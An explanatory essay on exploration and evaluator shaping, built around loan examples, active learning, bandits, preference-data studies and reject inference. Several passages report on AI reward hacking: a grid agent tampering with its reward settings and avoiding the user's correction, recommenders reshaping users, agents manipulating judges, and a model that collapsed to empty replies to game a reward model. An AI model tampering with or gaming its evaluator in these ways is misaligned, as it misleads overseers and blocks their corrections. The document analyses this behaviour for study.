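# Exploration and evaluator shaping: two ways a learner can influence its own data

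## How does a learner come to influence its own data?

Machine learning systems improve by comparing their outputs with recorded outcomes or human judgments. In textbook cases someone else collects these records, but in many working systems the learner's actions partly determine what they contain. For example, a credit model gets repayment data only from people the bank lends to, and a news site gets clicks only on the stories its software displays. Such a learner can do better in two very different ways. It can take actions that bring in information, such as making a trial loan to someone the bank would normally refuse. It can also raise its score by changing the people, feedback or rules that produce the score.

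A *learner* here is any system that adjusts its behaviour using data or feedback. A *label* is the recorded true outcome or human judgment for one case, such as whether a borrower repaid. The *evaluator* is the person, model or procedure that scores the learner, and the *standard* is the rule, goal or set of preferences that the score should reflect. For example, a risk officer who counts a bank's loan defaults is an evaluator, and the standard is that the bank should lend to people who repay. *Exploration* means choosing an action or a question to gain information, even if the immediate result is worse. *Evaluator shaping* means raising one's score by changing the evaluator or the standard instead of performing better under the existing standard.

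### The loop

Engineers call a system closed-loop when its outputs return as inputs, and open-loop when they don't. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies these terms to automated decisions about people. A model uses a person's measured features to make a prediction, and a rule, usually a cut-off, turns the prediction into a yes or a no. The person's features and outcome later join the data that train the next model if there is an outcome to add, which often depends on the decision.

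Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, break one round of this loop into five steps. For a lender they run like this:

1. The lender puts a model into use.
2. The population produces applicants, each with features such as income and an eventual outcome, repayment or default. Both can depend on the model.
3. The lender sees every applicant's features.
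4. The model gives each applicant a score, and the lender accepts those who reach the cut-off.
5. The lender sees the outcome for accepted applicants only.

The lender then retrains on the data it has and starts again. AI training can work similarly. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) surveys pipelines in which a model generates data, a further step checks and filters them, and the model trained on the result produces the next batch.

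Step five creates the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are visible only for cases the system decided to accept. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes an example from a microlending company where D’Amour consulted as a graduate student. The company had repayment data only for loans that its loan officers had approved. It was easy to check the AI system when it would have rejected one of these loans, because the loan had either gone bad or not, but there was no outcome to check when the system would have approved a loan the officers had refused.

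Suppose a lender has 100 applicants and approves 40, of whom 8 default, so its recorded default rate is 20%. It knows only the features of the other 60. Now suppose a new model would also approve 40 people, 30 whom the lender approved and 10 whom it refused. If 4 of those 30 defaulted, the new model's default rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all 10 of the refused applicants it approves repay, to 35%, if none do. More computing power won't narrow that range. To narrow it, the lender needs to either make assumptions about the applicants it refused or lend to some of them.

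Suppose the lender lends to 5 of the 60, and 3 of them default. The recorded default rate rises to 11 in 45 loans, or about 24%, but the lender now has five labels from a group that had none. This is a simple form of exploration, and the score gets worse at first. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates the situation to multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler faces several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one just played.

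A lender that never explores can go badly wrong even if nobody reacts to its model. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which everyone would repay. Each person has one feature, x, which equals −1 for nine people in ten and +1 for the rest. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It computes the score θx, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. With any θ above zero, only the +1 group gets loans. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to B, and the model predicts with increasing confidence that the −1 group would default. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, at which it accepts everyone. Retraining therefore moves θ as far from the best value as the model allows. The example is artificial (the model has no setting that expresses "everyone repays"), but it rules out a general guarantee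 that retraining on accepted cases will eventually correct the model.

### What an action can change

A learner's action can change which cases get a label, what the cases are like, or how the evaluator judges them. The same lender's default rate can illustrate all three. Suppose the lender records a default when a loan is 120 days overdue, and a year later its default rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. It again had 100 applicants and made 40 loans, but this time 4 defaulted.

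Perhaps the model has learned from its earlier records, including the trial loans, that a feature it had ignored predicts repayment well. The lender would then approve a different 40 applicants from much the same pool, and that choice would also determine whose labels the model receives next. Or perhaps the model is no better than before and the applicants have changed. People with irregular incomes may have heard that the lender rejects them and stopped applying, which would leave a safer pool.

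Suppose the lender's software also handles overdue accounts. Eight borrowers fall behind, as before, but the software renews four of the loans before day 120, giving each of those borrowers a new loan for the outstanding balance with a new due date. The lender records no default for these four borrowers.

| What happened | Loans | Borrowers 120 days behind on the original terms | Recorded defaults |
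|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| The model learned who repays | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Different people applied | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| The lender renewed overdue loans | 40 | 8 | 4 |

Only the renewals change the standard for default. A borrower defaults by failing to pay by a certain date, and a renewal replaces that date. With better selection or safer applicants, the standard stays the same and more borrowers meet it.

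The recorded rate cannot tell these histories apart. Part of the sorting has a standard formula, which Valdrighi and colleagues take from earlier work on *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the population they predict. Write D(φ) for the population that forms when model φ is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Then

J(φ, θ) = the average of ℓ(X, Y, θ) over people drawn from D(φ)

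is the error of model θ on the population that model φ brought about. Keep φ fixed and vary θ, and any improvement comes from better prediction. Keep θ fixed and vary φ, and it comes from a change in the population. For the lender, this means asking how the new model would have done on last year's applicants, and how the old one would do on this year's. The formula has no separate place for renewals, though. If Y is whatever the lender writes down, four renewed loans look just like four borrowers who have started to pay, and the change passes for a change in people. To catch it, someone has to keep a record of the original terms.

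Research on feedback loops deals mostly with labels and populations. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of loop, all of which can occur in lending. In the ML model loop, the lender gets labels only for approved borrowers. In the other four, the decision changes the cases: refused people stop applying (sampling), a loan changes someone's actual ability to repay (individual), repayment raises a credit score (feature), and a high interest rate makes default more likely (outcome). None of the five changes the evaluation standard. The closest they come is a footnote on evaluation data skewed by past decisions, but there the sample is distorted while the standard stays the same. In the published version of their paper, reprinted in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), they check the classification against 27 papers and find that it covers the examples in them.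 Those papers largely concern fairness, so the absence of loops that change the standard may reflect what fairness researchers look for more than how rare such loops are.

Feedback loops can cause harm, but they can also correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In another run, the software initially underestimated one group's interest, but the loop supplied accurate new observations that nearly eliminated the error.

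In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) set aside shifts in the cases that have an outside cause, such as an ageing population of patients. They divide the shifts a model causes into changes in who turns up and changes in how features relate to outcomes. A hospital triage system may alter which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms mean. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted may prompt care that prevents the readmission, so the same features no longer predict the same result.

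*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learner's own outputs cause in its input data. The main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard changing users as a form of cheating for a news service. They also stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. A good collision alarm, for example, helps people avoid the collisions it predicts, which is why they install it.

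The recommender is a harder case than the lender because its users fill two roles. They are the cases it makes predictions about, and when their clicks or ratings serve as the score, they are also the evaluator. Changing their tastes then changes both the cases and the evaluator. Krueger and colleagues see the same possibility in any system trained on human feedback, since it could satisfy people's preferences by making them easier to satisfy.

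Sometimes the feedback loop includes the systems that evaluate the learner. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes AI infrastructure in which training data, tools, reward models (models that score other models' outputs) and release checks all change together. It represents them as a single state s. The next state is F(s, a), where the action a and the data that follow both depend on the current s. The paper proposes a research field and does not measure how often problems occur. A release check can also change alongside a model without the model having changed it to its own advantage. But when the checks can change, nobody can assume that last month's score and this month's come from the same test.

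### Exploiting a standard and altering it

A score can be undeserved even when the standard hasn't changed. Suppose the lender's head office counts only defaults in a loan's first twelve months, and the lender switches to loans with tiny payments for a year and a large one in month thirteen. Its score improves, though its borrowers are no safer, because it has exploited a flaw that was already in the rule.

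*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this distinction for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. In *reward gaming*, the learner exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, while in *reward tampering* it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward function will in principle fix reward gaming, but a learner that can tamper with one function may be able to tamper with its replacement.

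*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies tampering but not gaming. In its running example, an agent on a small grid pushes objects into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there, but the reward program rewards rocks until the agent visits the user's square, which corrects the program. Two more squares hold the settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one flips its setting between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both to +1 and collect both kinds of object. Going around the user also counts as tampering because it prevents the correction, so a learner can interfere with a standard by keeping it from changing.

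Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts misbehaviour by language-model agents along similar lines, using "tampering" for changes to what gets measured and "proxy gaming" for exploiting a weak measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead classifies reward hacking by where it occurs: in surface features of an answer, the evaluator, or the environment in which scoring happens. Its evaluator category includes both exploiting a judge's blind spots, which leaves the judge unchanged, and manipulating the judge, which may change it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments but calls the boundary fuzzy, because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task.

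Whether the lender's renewals count as tampering depends on how the standard is described. If the standard is repayment on the terms first agreed, a renewal changes the standard by replacing those terms. If the standard is "not overdue on the books", in a business that has always allowed renewals, the lender has only found a loophole in a fixed rule. The same difficulty arises in Everitt and colleagues' grid, where an observer can identify tampering only after deciding which squares count as the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on.

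Bank supervisors have faced this problem in practice. Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy* of June 2000, a lender that extends an overdue instalment loan shows the account as current at once. The policy warns that permissive use of extensions and renewals "can cloud the true performance and delinquency status of the portfolio", but it does not forbid them, since a borrower who has lost a job may well recover. For credit cards and similar accounts, it asks for at least three consecutive monthly payments before a lender resets the account to current, and it bars the lender from advancing the money for those payments. It allows at most one reset in twelve months and two in five years, with a separate allowance for workout programmes.

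### A criterion to test

These cases suggest that a learner is exploring when it gathers information about the world, and shaping its evaluator when it changes the standard that decides its score. The five trial loans gathered information, while the four renewals, as described, changed the standard. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for one design of agent. Under stated assumptions, the only reason that agent can have to influence what users tell it is to make the information reveal more about what they want. Whether a learning process lets the learner shift its own goal is a separate question with its own formal definitions.

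The criterion is so far only a claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. It doesn't cover the lender whose applicants changed, since that lender neither learned anything nor changed the standard. It also doesn't test whether an act is decent, since, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent that only wants information might interrogate its user by force. And a single act can be both exploration and evaluator shaping. Renewing a loan may hide a default and also reveal, six months later, that the borrower's trouble was temporary. In such a case, it helps to ask whether the lender would still renew the loan if head office kept counting it as overdue. If it would, the lender has some reason for renewing other than the score.

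## What do active learning and bandit methods gain by choosing their data?

The five trial loans raised the lender's recorded default rate, so they were worth making only for the labels they produced. Labels are worth more for some cases than for others, and two fields of research study how to choose the cases. In *active learning*, a learner has plenty of unlabeled cases and pays for each label it requests. In a *bandit* problem, such as a gambler's choice among several slot machines, the learner doesn't pay separately for information, but trying a poor machine means forgoing what a better one would have paid.

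### Choosing which cases to label

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the central idea of active learning: a learner that chooses its own training data can become more accurate with fewer labels. This matters most where cases are cheap and labels are not. Recorded speech costs little to collect, for example, but someone has to listen to it and mark where each sound begins and ends. That example comes from Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, who also sets out the loop that most methods follow:

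1. Start with a pool of unlabelled cases.
2. Pick a few at random and get their labels.
3. Fit a model to the labels so far.
4. Rate each remaining case by how informative its label would be.
5. Request the label of the top-rated case, add it to the data and go back to step 3.

The methods differ mainly in step 4. The simplest rating is the model's uncertainty. If the label is yes or no and the model gives "yes" a probability p, the entropy

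H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures that uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the model is sure and 1 when p is 0.5. *Uncertainty sampling* requests the label with the highest entropy, which for a yes-or-no label means the case nearest the model's dividing line.

But a model can be uncertain because it has seen too little data, or because the outcome really is a coin toss. Only in the first situation will a label teach it much. *Expected information gain* separates the two. Write θ for the model's unknown parameters, D for the labels so far, x for a candidate case and y for its label. The gain is

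I(θ; y | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − the average of H(y | x, θ) over plausible values of θ.

The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction after averaging over all the plausible models. The second is the average uncertainty of those models' individual predictions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the fact that the difference between the two terms equals the expected drop in uncertainty about θ, which is much harder to compute directly.

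Suppose a lender has two equally plausible models. Both put the first applicant's chance of repayment at 50%, but one puts the second applicant's at 90% and the other at 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both applicants, so uncertainty sampling rates them the same. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first applicant and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second, because the second applicant's repayment or default would be strong evidence for one of the models. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies this approach to classifying galaxies, attributes a high gain to "confident disagreement between possible models".

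### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Finding a cut-off on a line is the standard example of how choosing data can save labels. Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone below some unknown cut-off defaults while everyone above it repays. The learner first requests the label of an applicant at 0.5. If that person repays, the cut-off is lower, so the learner next requests the label of someone at 0.25; if the person defaults, it requests one at 0.75. Each label halves the interval where the cut-off can be, so ten labels narrow it to 1/2¹⁰, or about one part in 1,000.

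With random labels, the learner needs roughly 1,000 for the same precision, because that is how many random applicants it takes for neighbours to be about a thousandth apart. Most of those labels add no information, because once the learner has narrowed the cut-off to an interval a hundredth wide, 99 random applicants in 100 fall outside it and the learner already knows their labels. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact count for this problem, in which log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels do as well as m random ones. That is about 11 chosen labels for 1,000 random ones and, as Dasgupta notes, about 20 for a million.

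Few problems are this favourable. Suppose instead that the only people who repay are in a band one thousandth wide, somewhere on the line. A default anywhere else doesn't show which direction the band is in, so the learner can't start halving until it hits the band, which may take about 1,000 labels. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), the learner can also submit a set of candidate rules and receive a case that all of them classify wrongly. For problems like the band, this can be exponentially more powerful than requesting labels.

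The savings also shrink when no rule is perfect. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, ε the extra error the learner will tolerate, and d a standard measure of how varied the candidate rules are. Dasgupta reports that for some populations every active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² labels, while one that labels randomly chosen examples needs at least on the order of dν/ε². If the best rule is wrong about one time in ten, choosing which examples to label can reduce the number of labels by a factor of about ten, however small ε is. That is useful, but much smaller than the exponential saving on the line.

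### Learning while the payoffs count

Suppose the gambler has two slot machines, or *arms*, each of which pays one unit or nothing on each play. Arm A pays with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, but the gambler doesn't know this. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the average payoff lost by not playing the best arm every time. Over T plays it is

R(T) = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

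where μ* is the best arm's average payoff and μ_t is the average payoff of the arm chosen on play t. Here every play of A adds 0.1 to the regret.

A greedy gambler tries each arm once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. The chance that A pays on its trial and B doesn't is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A's average is then 1 and B's is 0. A's average will fall towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because A has already paid once. B's average stays at 0 because the gambler never plays it again. So one time in five the greedy gambler stays with the worse arm forever, earning about 100 units less per 1,000 plays than B would pay.

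The *upper-confidence-bound* rule prevents this by giving each arm a bonus for being little known. In its best-known form, the gambler plays the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of plays so far and n is how many of them went to that arm. After the same unlucky start, A goes first again. Its bonus shrinks as it gets more plays, while B's slowly grows. Even if A paid on every play, B would overtake it after six plays, with 1.89 against 1.85, so the gambler returns to B on the seventh play at the latest. In the long run the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, whereas a greedy gambler who is stuck on A loses the same amount on every play.

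*Thompson sampling* achieves a similar result by sampling at random. The gambler keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff rate, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If the gambler initially treats all rates as equally likely, B still has a one-in-six chance of being played next after the unlucky start. The distributions narrow as evidence builds up, and the gambler plays the worse-looking arm less often.

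### Why a chosen sample misleads

A greedy active learner can get stuck in the same way. Dasgupta gives an example with four groups along a line, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. In lending terms, everyone in the lowest group defaults, everyone in the second repays, the lower half of the third defaults and the upper half repays, and everyone in the top group repays. A small random sample will probably come from the two large groups, which puts the first estimated cut-off within the third group. The learner then keeps requesting the label of the case nearest its cut-off and never leaves that group. Its final cut-off, in the middle of the third group, wrongly rejects the whole second group, an error rate of 5%. A cut-off below the second group would reduce the error rate to 2.5%, but the learner never finds it, even with unlimited labels.

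One remedy is to keep every rule that still fits the labels reasonably well, instead of only the best one. The learner requests a label whenever the remaining rules disagree about a case, and otherwise fills in the label they all agree on. In the example, the remaining rules include cut-offs on both sides of the second group, so the learner eventually asks about it. This method is much less selective than asking only about the most uncertain case, but it keeps the exponential reduction in labels in many problems where a perfect rule exists.

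Another remedy is to choose cases at random, with known probabilities, and correct for those probabilities afterwards. Suppose a learner has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are borderline and 900 look clear. It requests each borderline label with probability 0.5 and each clear one with probability 0.1, and gets 50 borderline labels and 90 clear ones. Its model is wrong on 20 of these borderline cases and 9 of the clear ones. The raw error rate is 29 in 140, or 21%, which is too high because borderline cases are overrepresented. To correct this, the learner gives each case an *importance weight* of 1/p, where p is the probability that it chose the case. Each borderline error then counts twice and each clear error ten times, which gives 40 + 90 = 130 errors in 1,000 cases, or 13%.

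The correction works only if the learner recorded p when it chose each case, and p was above zero for every case. A lender that refuses everyone below a strict cut-off has no outcomes for those applicants to reweight, which is one reason to make trial loans by lottery. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a case chosen with probability 0.001 counts a thousand times, so a single odd label can ruin the estimate. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford use weights to remove the sampling bias while controlling this variance, which lets them prove limits on how many labels their learner needs.

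Choosing each question based on earlier answers creates another statistical problem, because many standard confidence intervals assume that the choice of questions did not depend on the answers. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove guarantees for a method that handles this by asking the whole list of questions a second time and fitting the final model only to the new answers. This restores the guarantee but requires a second set of labels.

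### Two studies of preference data that disagree

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. These labels are expensive, especially when they require an expert, so active learning seems well suited to choosing which comparisons to label. Two studies from 2026 tested it and reached opposite conclusions.

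Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models of very different sizes. Twenty small neural networks predicted the quality of each answer, and the spread of their predictions measured uncertainty. For each prompt, the method picked two answers and a large language model judged which was better. The networks trained on these judgements before the next batch of 64 prompts. The researchers then used the finished dataset to train a model with 8 billion parameters by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers, and measured the average change on four benchmarks.

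Random pairs raised that average by 0.046. The researchers' version of Thompson sampling, which pairs an answer that may be the best with one that may be the worst, raised it by 0.127. With either this method or a similar one based on upper confidence bounds, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drew all candidate answers from the current version of the model being trained. It used 10,000 examples in each setting and four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons. The model trained on actively chosen pairs did so in 49.0%,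 so it was no better than when it started.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | 30 different models | The model in training |
| What the method chooses | Two answers to every prompt | Prompts, then pairs of answers |
| Measure of success | Average change on four benchmarks | Win rate against the starting version |
| Random pairs | +0.046 | 54.7% |
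| Actively chosen pairs | +0.127 | 49.0% |

The disagreement may come from the source of the answers. The amount of data probably doesn't explain it, since the gains in the first study already appeared at 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from their Thompson method fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. The method needs bad answers as well as good ones, and answers from a single model may be too alike for the choice of pairs to matter much. Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a capable model's own answers are already good enough for training that random pairs will do. This remains a guess because neither study tried the other's method on its own answers.

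The positive result is also weaker evidence for exploration than it first appears, because a clear contrast between the paired answers seems to matter more than uncertainty in this kind of training. One comparison method in Melikidze and colleagues' study always paired the answer of a 32-billion-parameter model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumed that the larger model's was better. It measured no uncertainty and requested no labels, yet it scored 0.137, the highest of all. The method that chose the most uncertain pairs gained only 0.016, less than random choice. It kept picking small, older models, whose erratic answers were hard to predict. Established bandit methods also did badly, because they are designed to find good answers and so tended to pair two good ones. For one of them, the preferred answers averaged 4.86 on the judge's five-point scale and the rejected ones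 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for the study's Thompson method.

In another test, the researchers used the data to train a reward model. The fixed pairing gained only 0.100, against 0.278 for random pairs and 0.339 for the upper-confidence-bound method. This is weaker evidence for choosing adaptively than it looks, because the upper-confidence-bound method's average gain over five random seeds was 0.282, about the same as the figure for random pairs. The researchers had tuned the method's settings separately for the two kinds of training, which may account for some of the difference. The gains from DPO were more consistent, averaging 0.114 and 0.101 for the two new methods over five seeds, but they depend on the training algorithm. Under SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and the Thompson method 0.181, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs.

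Zhao and Jun add a third result from 2026, and their advice is nearly the reverse of Melikidze and colleagues'. They look for pairs that are close to a tie. For each pair they estimate the gap in quality and put a confidence interval around it, then choose the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

This is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning the learner can't yet tell which answer people prefer. A wide interval entirely above zero needs no more labels. On a public set of human comparisons, the method predicted preferences more accurately than random choice and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. It trained only a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, which is much easier than retraining the whole model.

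The two pieces of advice are compatible because the labels serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun want to predict the order of every pair, and the doubtful pairs matter most for that. A model that is learning to write better answers may gain more from seeing a good answer next to a bad one. Even for prediction, focusing too much on doubtful pairs can hurt results. In Zhao and Jun's simulated data, a method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than the others because it kept selecting similar hard pairs and neglected the rest.

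Active selection also took longer in Oh and colleagues' experiment, where one round of choosing and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time isn't worth it when another model supplies the labels almost for free, but it might be if each label took a doctor ten minutes. Both of the conflicting studies used models as judges, so neither tested the case where labels take an expert's time.

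### What the choice leaves unchanged

In all of these methods, the learner's choice determines which answers it gets, but not what the answers would be. Each case in the pool has its label before anyone asks for it, and the population on which the learner will be tested stays the same. Playing a slot machine doesn't change its odds. For comparisons, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

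P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the hidden qualities of the two answers. Equal qualities give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Nothing in the formula depends on which questions the learner asked before. Under these assumptions a learner can choose its questions as cunningly as it likes, and its expected score on the test population will still improve only if its predictions or choices do.

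Real labels don't always behave this way. A loan can change whether someone can repay, and people may form a preference while answering questions about it. When people disagree, the answer can also depend on whom the learner asks, even if nobody changes their mind.

A fixed standard can also be a bad one. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a 2-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model gradually stopped answering. Its average reply to 16 sample prompts shrank from 206 characters to zero after 500 steps, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. The reward model had not changed, so this was reward gaming, not tampering. Active selection seemed to protect against such collapses in some settings. With this model and reward model, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points when pairs were chosen randomly and barely changed when they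 were chosen actively. With a different model, reward model and set of prompts, the pattern reversed, and accuracy fell by 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection. Each average covers only three runs, and results varied so widely between runs that a single collapse could explain either difference.

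## How can a lender learn about the applicants it turns away?

A lender can't get a label for a loan it never made, whereas an active learner can usually get one for any case in its pool. The lender can make trial loans to some of the people it would normally refuse, or it can use *reject inference*, which uses the records of accepted borrowers and some assumptions to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Only trial lending adds observations, because the labels that reject inference adds to the training data come from a model or an analyst.

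Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference works. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, says that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others report moderate gains. The results depend largely on why the lender rejected applicants.

### Why the reason for a refusal matters

Suppose 200 applicants have identical records, with the same income, age and credit history. The lender accepts 100 of them, and 10 default. If it chose those 100 by lottery, about 10 of the other 100 would have defaulted too. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random*. Write X for the recorded features, y for the outcome and a for whether the lender accepted the person. The condition is

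P(a | X, y) = P(a | X),

which means that among people with the same records, the lender is as likely to accept someone who would default as someone who would repay.

Now suppose a loan officer met all 200 applicants and refused the ones who seemed evasive about their debts, without recording the reason. Perhaps 40 of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted. These outcomes are *missing not at random*, because the decision depended on something that predicts repayment but is absent from X. In both situations, the lender's files contain 200 identical records, 100 loans and 10 defaults, so the lender cannot calculate from them whether 10 or 40 of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Banasik and Crook (2005) note in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that many researchers trace the need for reject inference to a missing variable of this kind.

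*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives some ordinary ways for this to happen. Staff may refuse an applicant who has a court judgment for debt even though the credit model recommended approval. A lender may also lose access to a feature that an older model used, because of a new privacy rule, for example. If a lender always follows the same model and keeps all the model's inputs, the repayment outcomes of rejected applicants are much closer to missing at random.

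Even then, a strict cut-off leaves no low-scoring borrowers in the data, so a model has to extrapolate from people with higher scores.

### Ways to fill in the missing outcomes

The main methods of reject inference differ in how they use the refused applicants' features, and each relies on an assumption that the lender can't confirm from its records.

| Method | What the lender does | What has to be true |
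|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off augmentation | Scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones, then labels everyone above a chosen risk as a default | The model works for people unlike those in its training data |
| Parcelling | Groups refused applicants by score and labels part of each group as defaults, usually a larger part than among accepted borrowers with similar scores | The analyst has guessed the extra risk correctly |
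| Reweighting | Invents no labels, but gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused | The recorded features explain the decisions, and some similar people got loans |
| Heckman model | Fits one equation for acceptance and one for repayment, and estimates how their unexplained parts are related | The assumed form of that relationship is right |
| Self-training | Labels the refused applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently, retrains and repeats | Confident predictions are also accurate |

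As an example of parcelling, suppose a score band contains 100 refused applicants, and 10% of the accepted borrowers in that band defaulted. If the analyst thinks refused applicants are twice as risky, the lender picks 20 of the 100 at random and labels them as defaults. That number depends on the analyst's assumption about how much riskier refused applicants are.

A lender can use the Heckman model to try to estimate that extra risk from the data. Suppose some people got loans although their records made a refusal likely, and they default less often than their records would predict. The lender probably accepted them for reasons that are missing from their records and that also predict repayment. The model then assigns refused applicants a higher risk than their records suggest. It is one of the few methods designed for outcomes missing not at random.

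### A test with randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference test their models only on accepted borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues also had data on 1,967 applications that Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way, 39% went bad.

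Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If those rates held when it made the random loans, about 73% to 84% of loans to people it normally refused would have gone bad, bringing the average up to 66%. So Monedo's model was useful, but perhaps one in five of the people it turned away would have repaid.

The researchers trained credit models that handled the refused applicants in different ways, then tested them on the random loans. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing would score 0.5. They also calculated how many approved loans would default if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants rated safest.

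| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans per 100 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9 |
| Label them all as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4 |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6 |
| Heckman model (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5 |
| The researchers' version of self-training | 0.817 | 22.1 |

The established methods made little difference, and labelling every rejected applicant as a default made the results clearly worse. Earlier, *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) similarly reported no improvement from augmentation or a form of parcelling, although its new models did bring an improvement.

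Kozodoi and colleagues got their better result by labelling fewer refused applicants. Their method first drops those least like accepted borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they add little information. A simple model then labels some of the rest, more of them as defaults than as repayments, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. Dropping applicants contributed most of the gain, but the method prevented only about two bad loans in every 100.

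Judging a model on accepted loans alone caused a much larger error. The model's estimated AUC was typically off by 0.12, nearly seven times the improvement from the best training method. In a simulation with 500 rounds of lending and retraining, this kind of evaluation predicted that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, but the true figure among new applicants was 21%.

To correct the evaluation, the researchers randomly labeled each refused applicant as defaulting or repaying, using a default probability based on earlier credit scores. They calculated the model's performance, repeated this with new random labels and averaged the results. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the AUC fell to 0.01. They estimate that better training would add $2.97 to the profit on an average loan, while better evaluation would add $29.27 by helping the lender choose how many people to accept. These estimates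 assume a $375 loan on which a default costs the lender half of what the borrower owes.

All of these comparisons depended on the 1,967 random loans. Without them, nobody could have known that the invented labels had made the estimates more accurate.

### What a bank's own records can't settle

Monedo's case was probably relatively easy, because software made its lending decisions. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, the Heckman model did badly when decisions followed the recorded features, and beat their method only when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions for reasons missing from the data. A lender can't tell from its records which situation it is in, because the difference depends on information it didn't record.

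A lender could use a *shadow variable*, a feature that predicts repayment but has no direct influence on the lender's decision. Suppose applicants answer a survey about whether they keep a household budget, and loan officers never see the answers. If budgeters repay more often, and accepted applicants include a larger share of budgeters than refused applicants with otherwise similar records, the officers must have been responding to something else associated with repayment. The size of the difference helps the lender estimate how much that affected their decisions.

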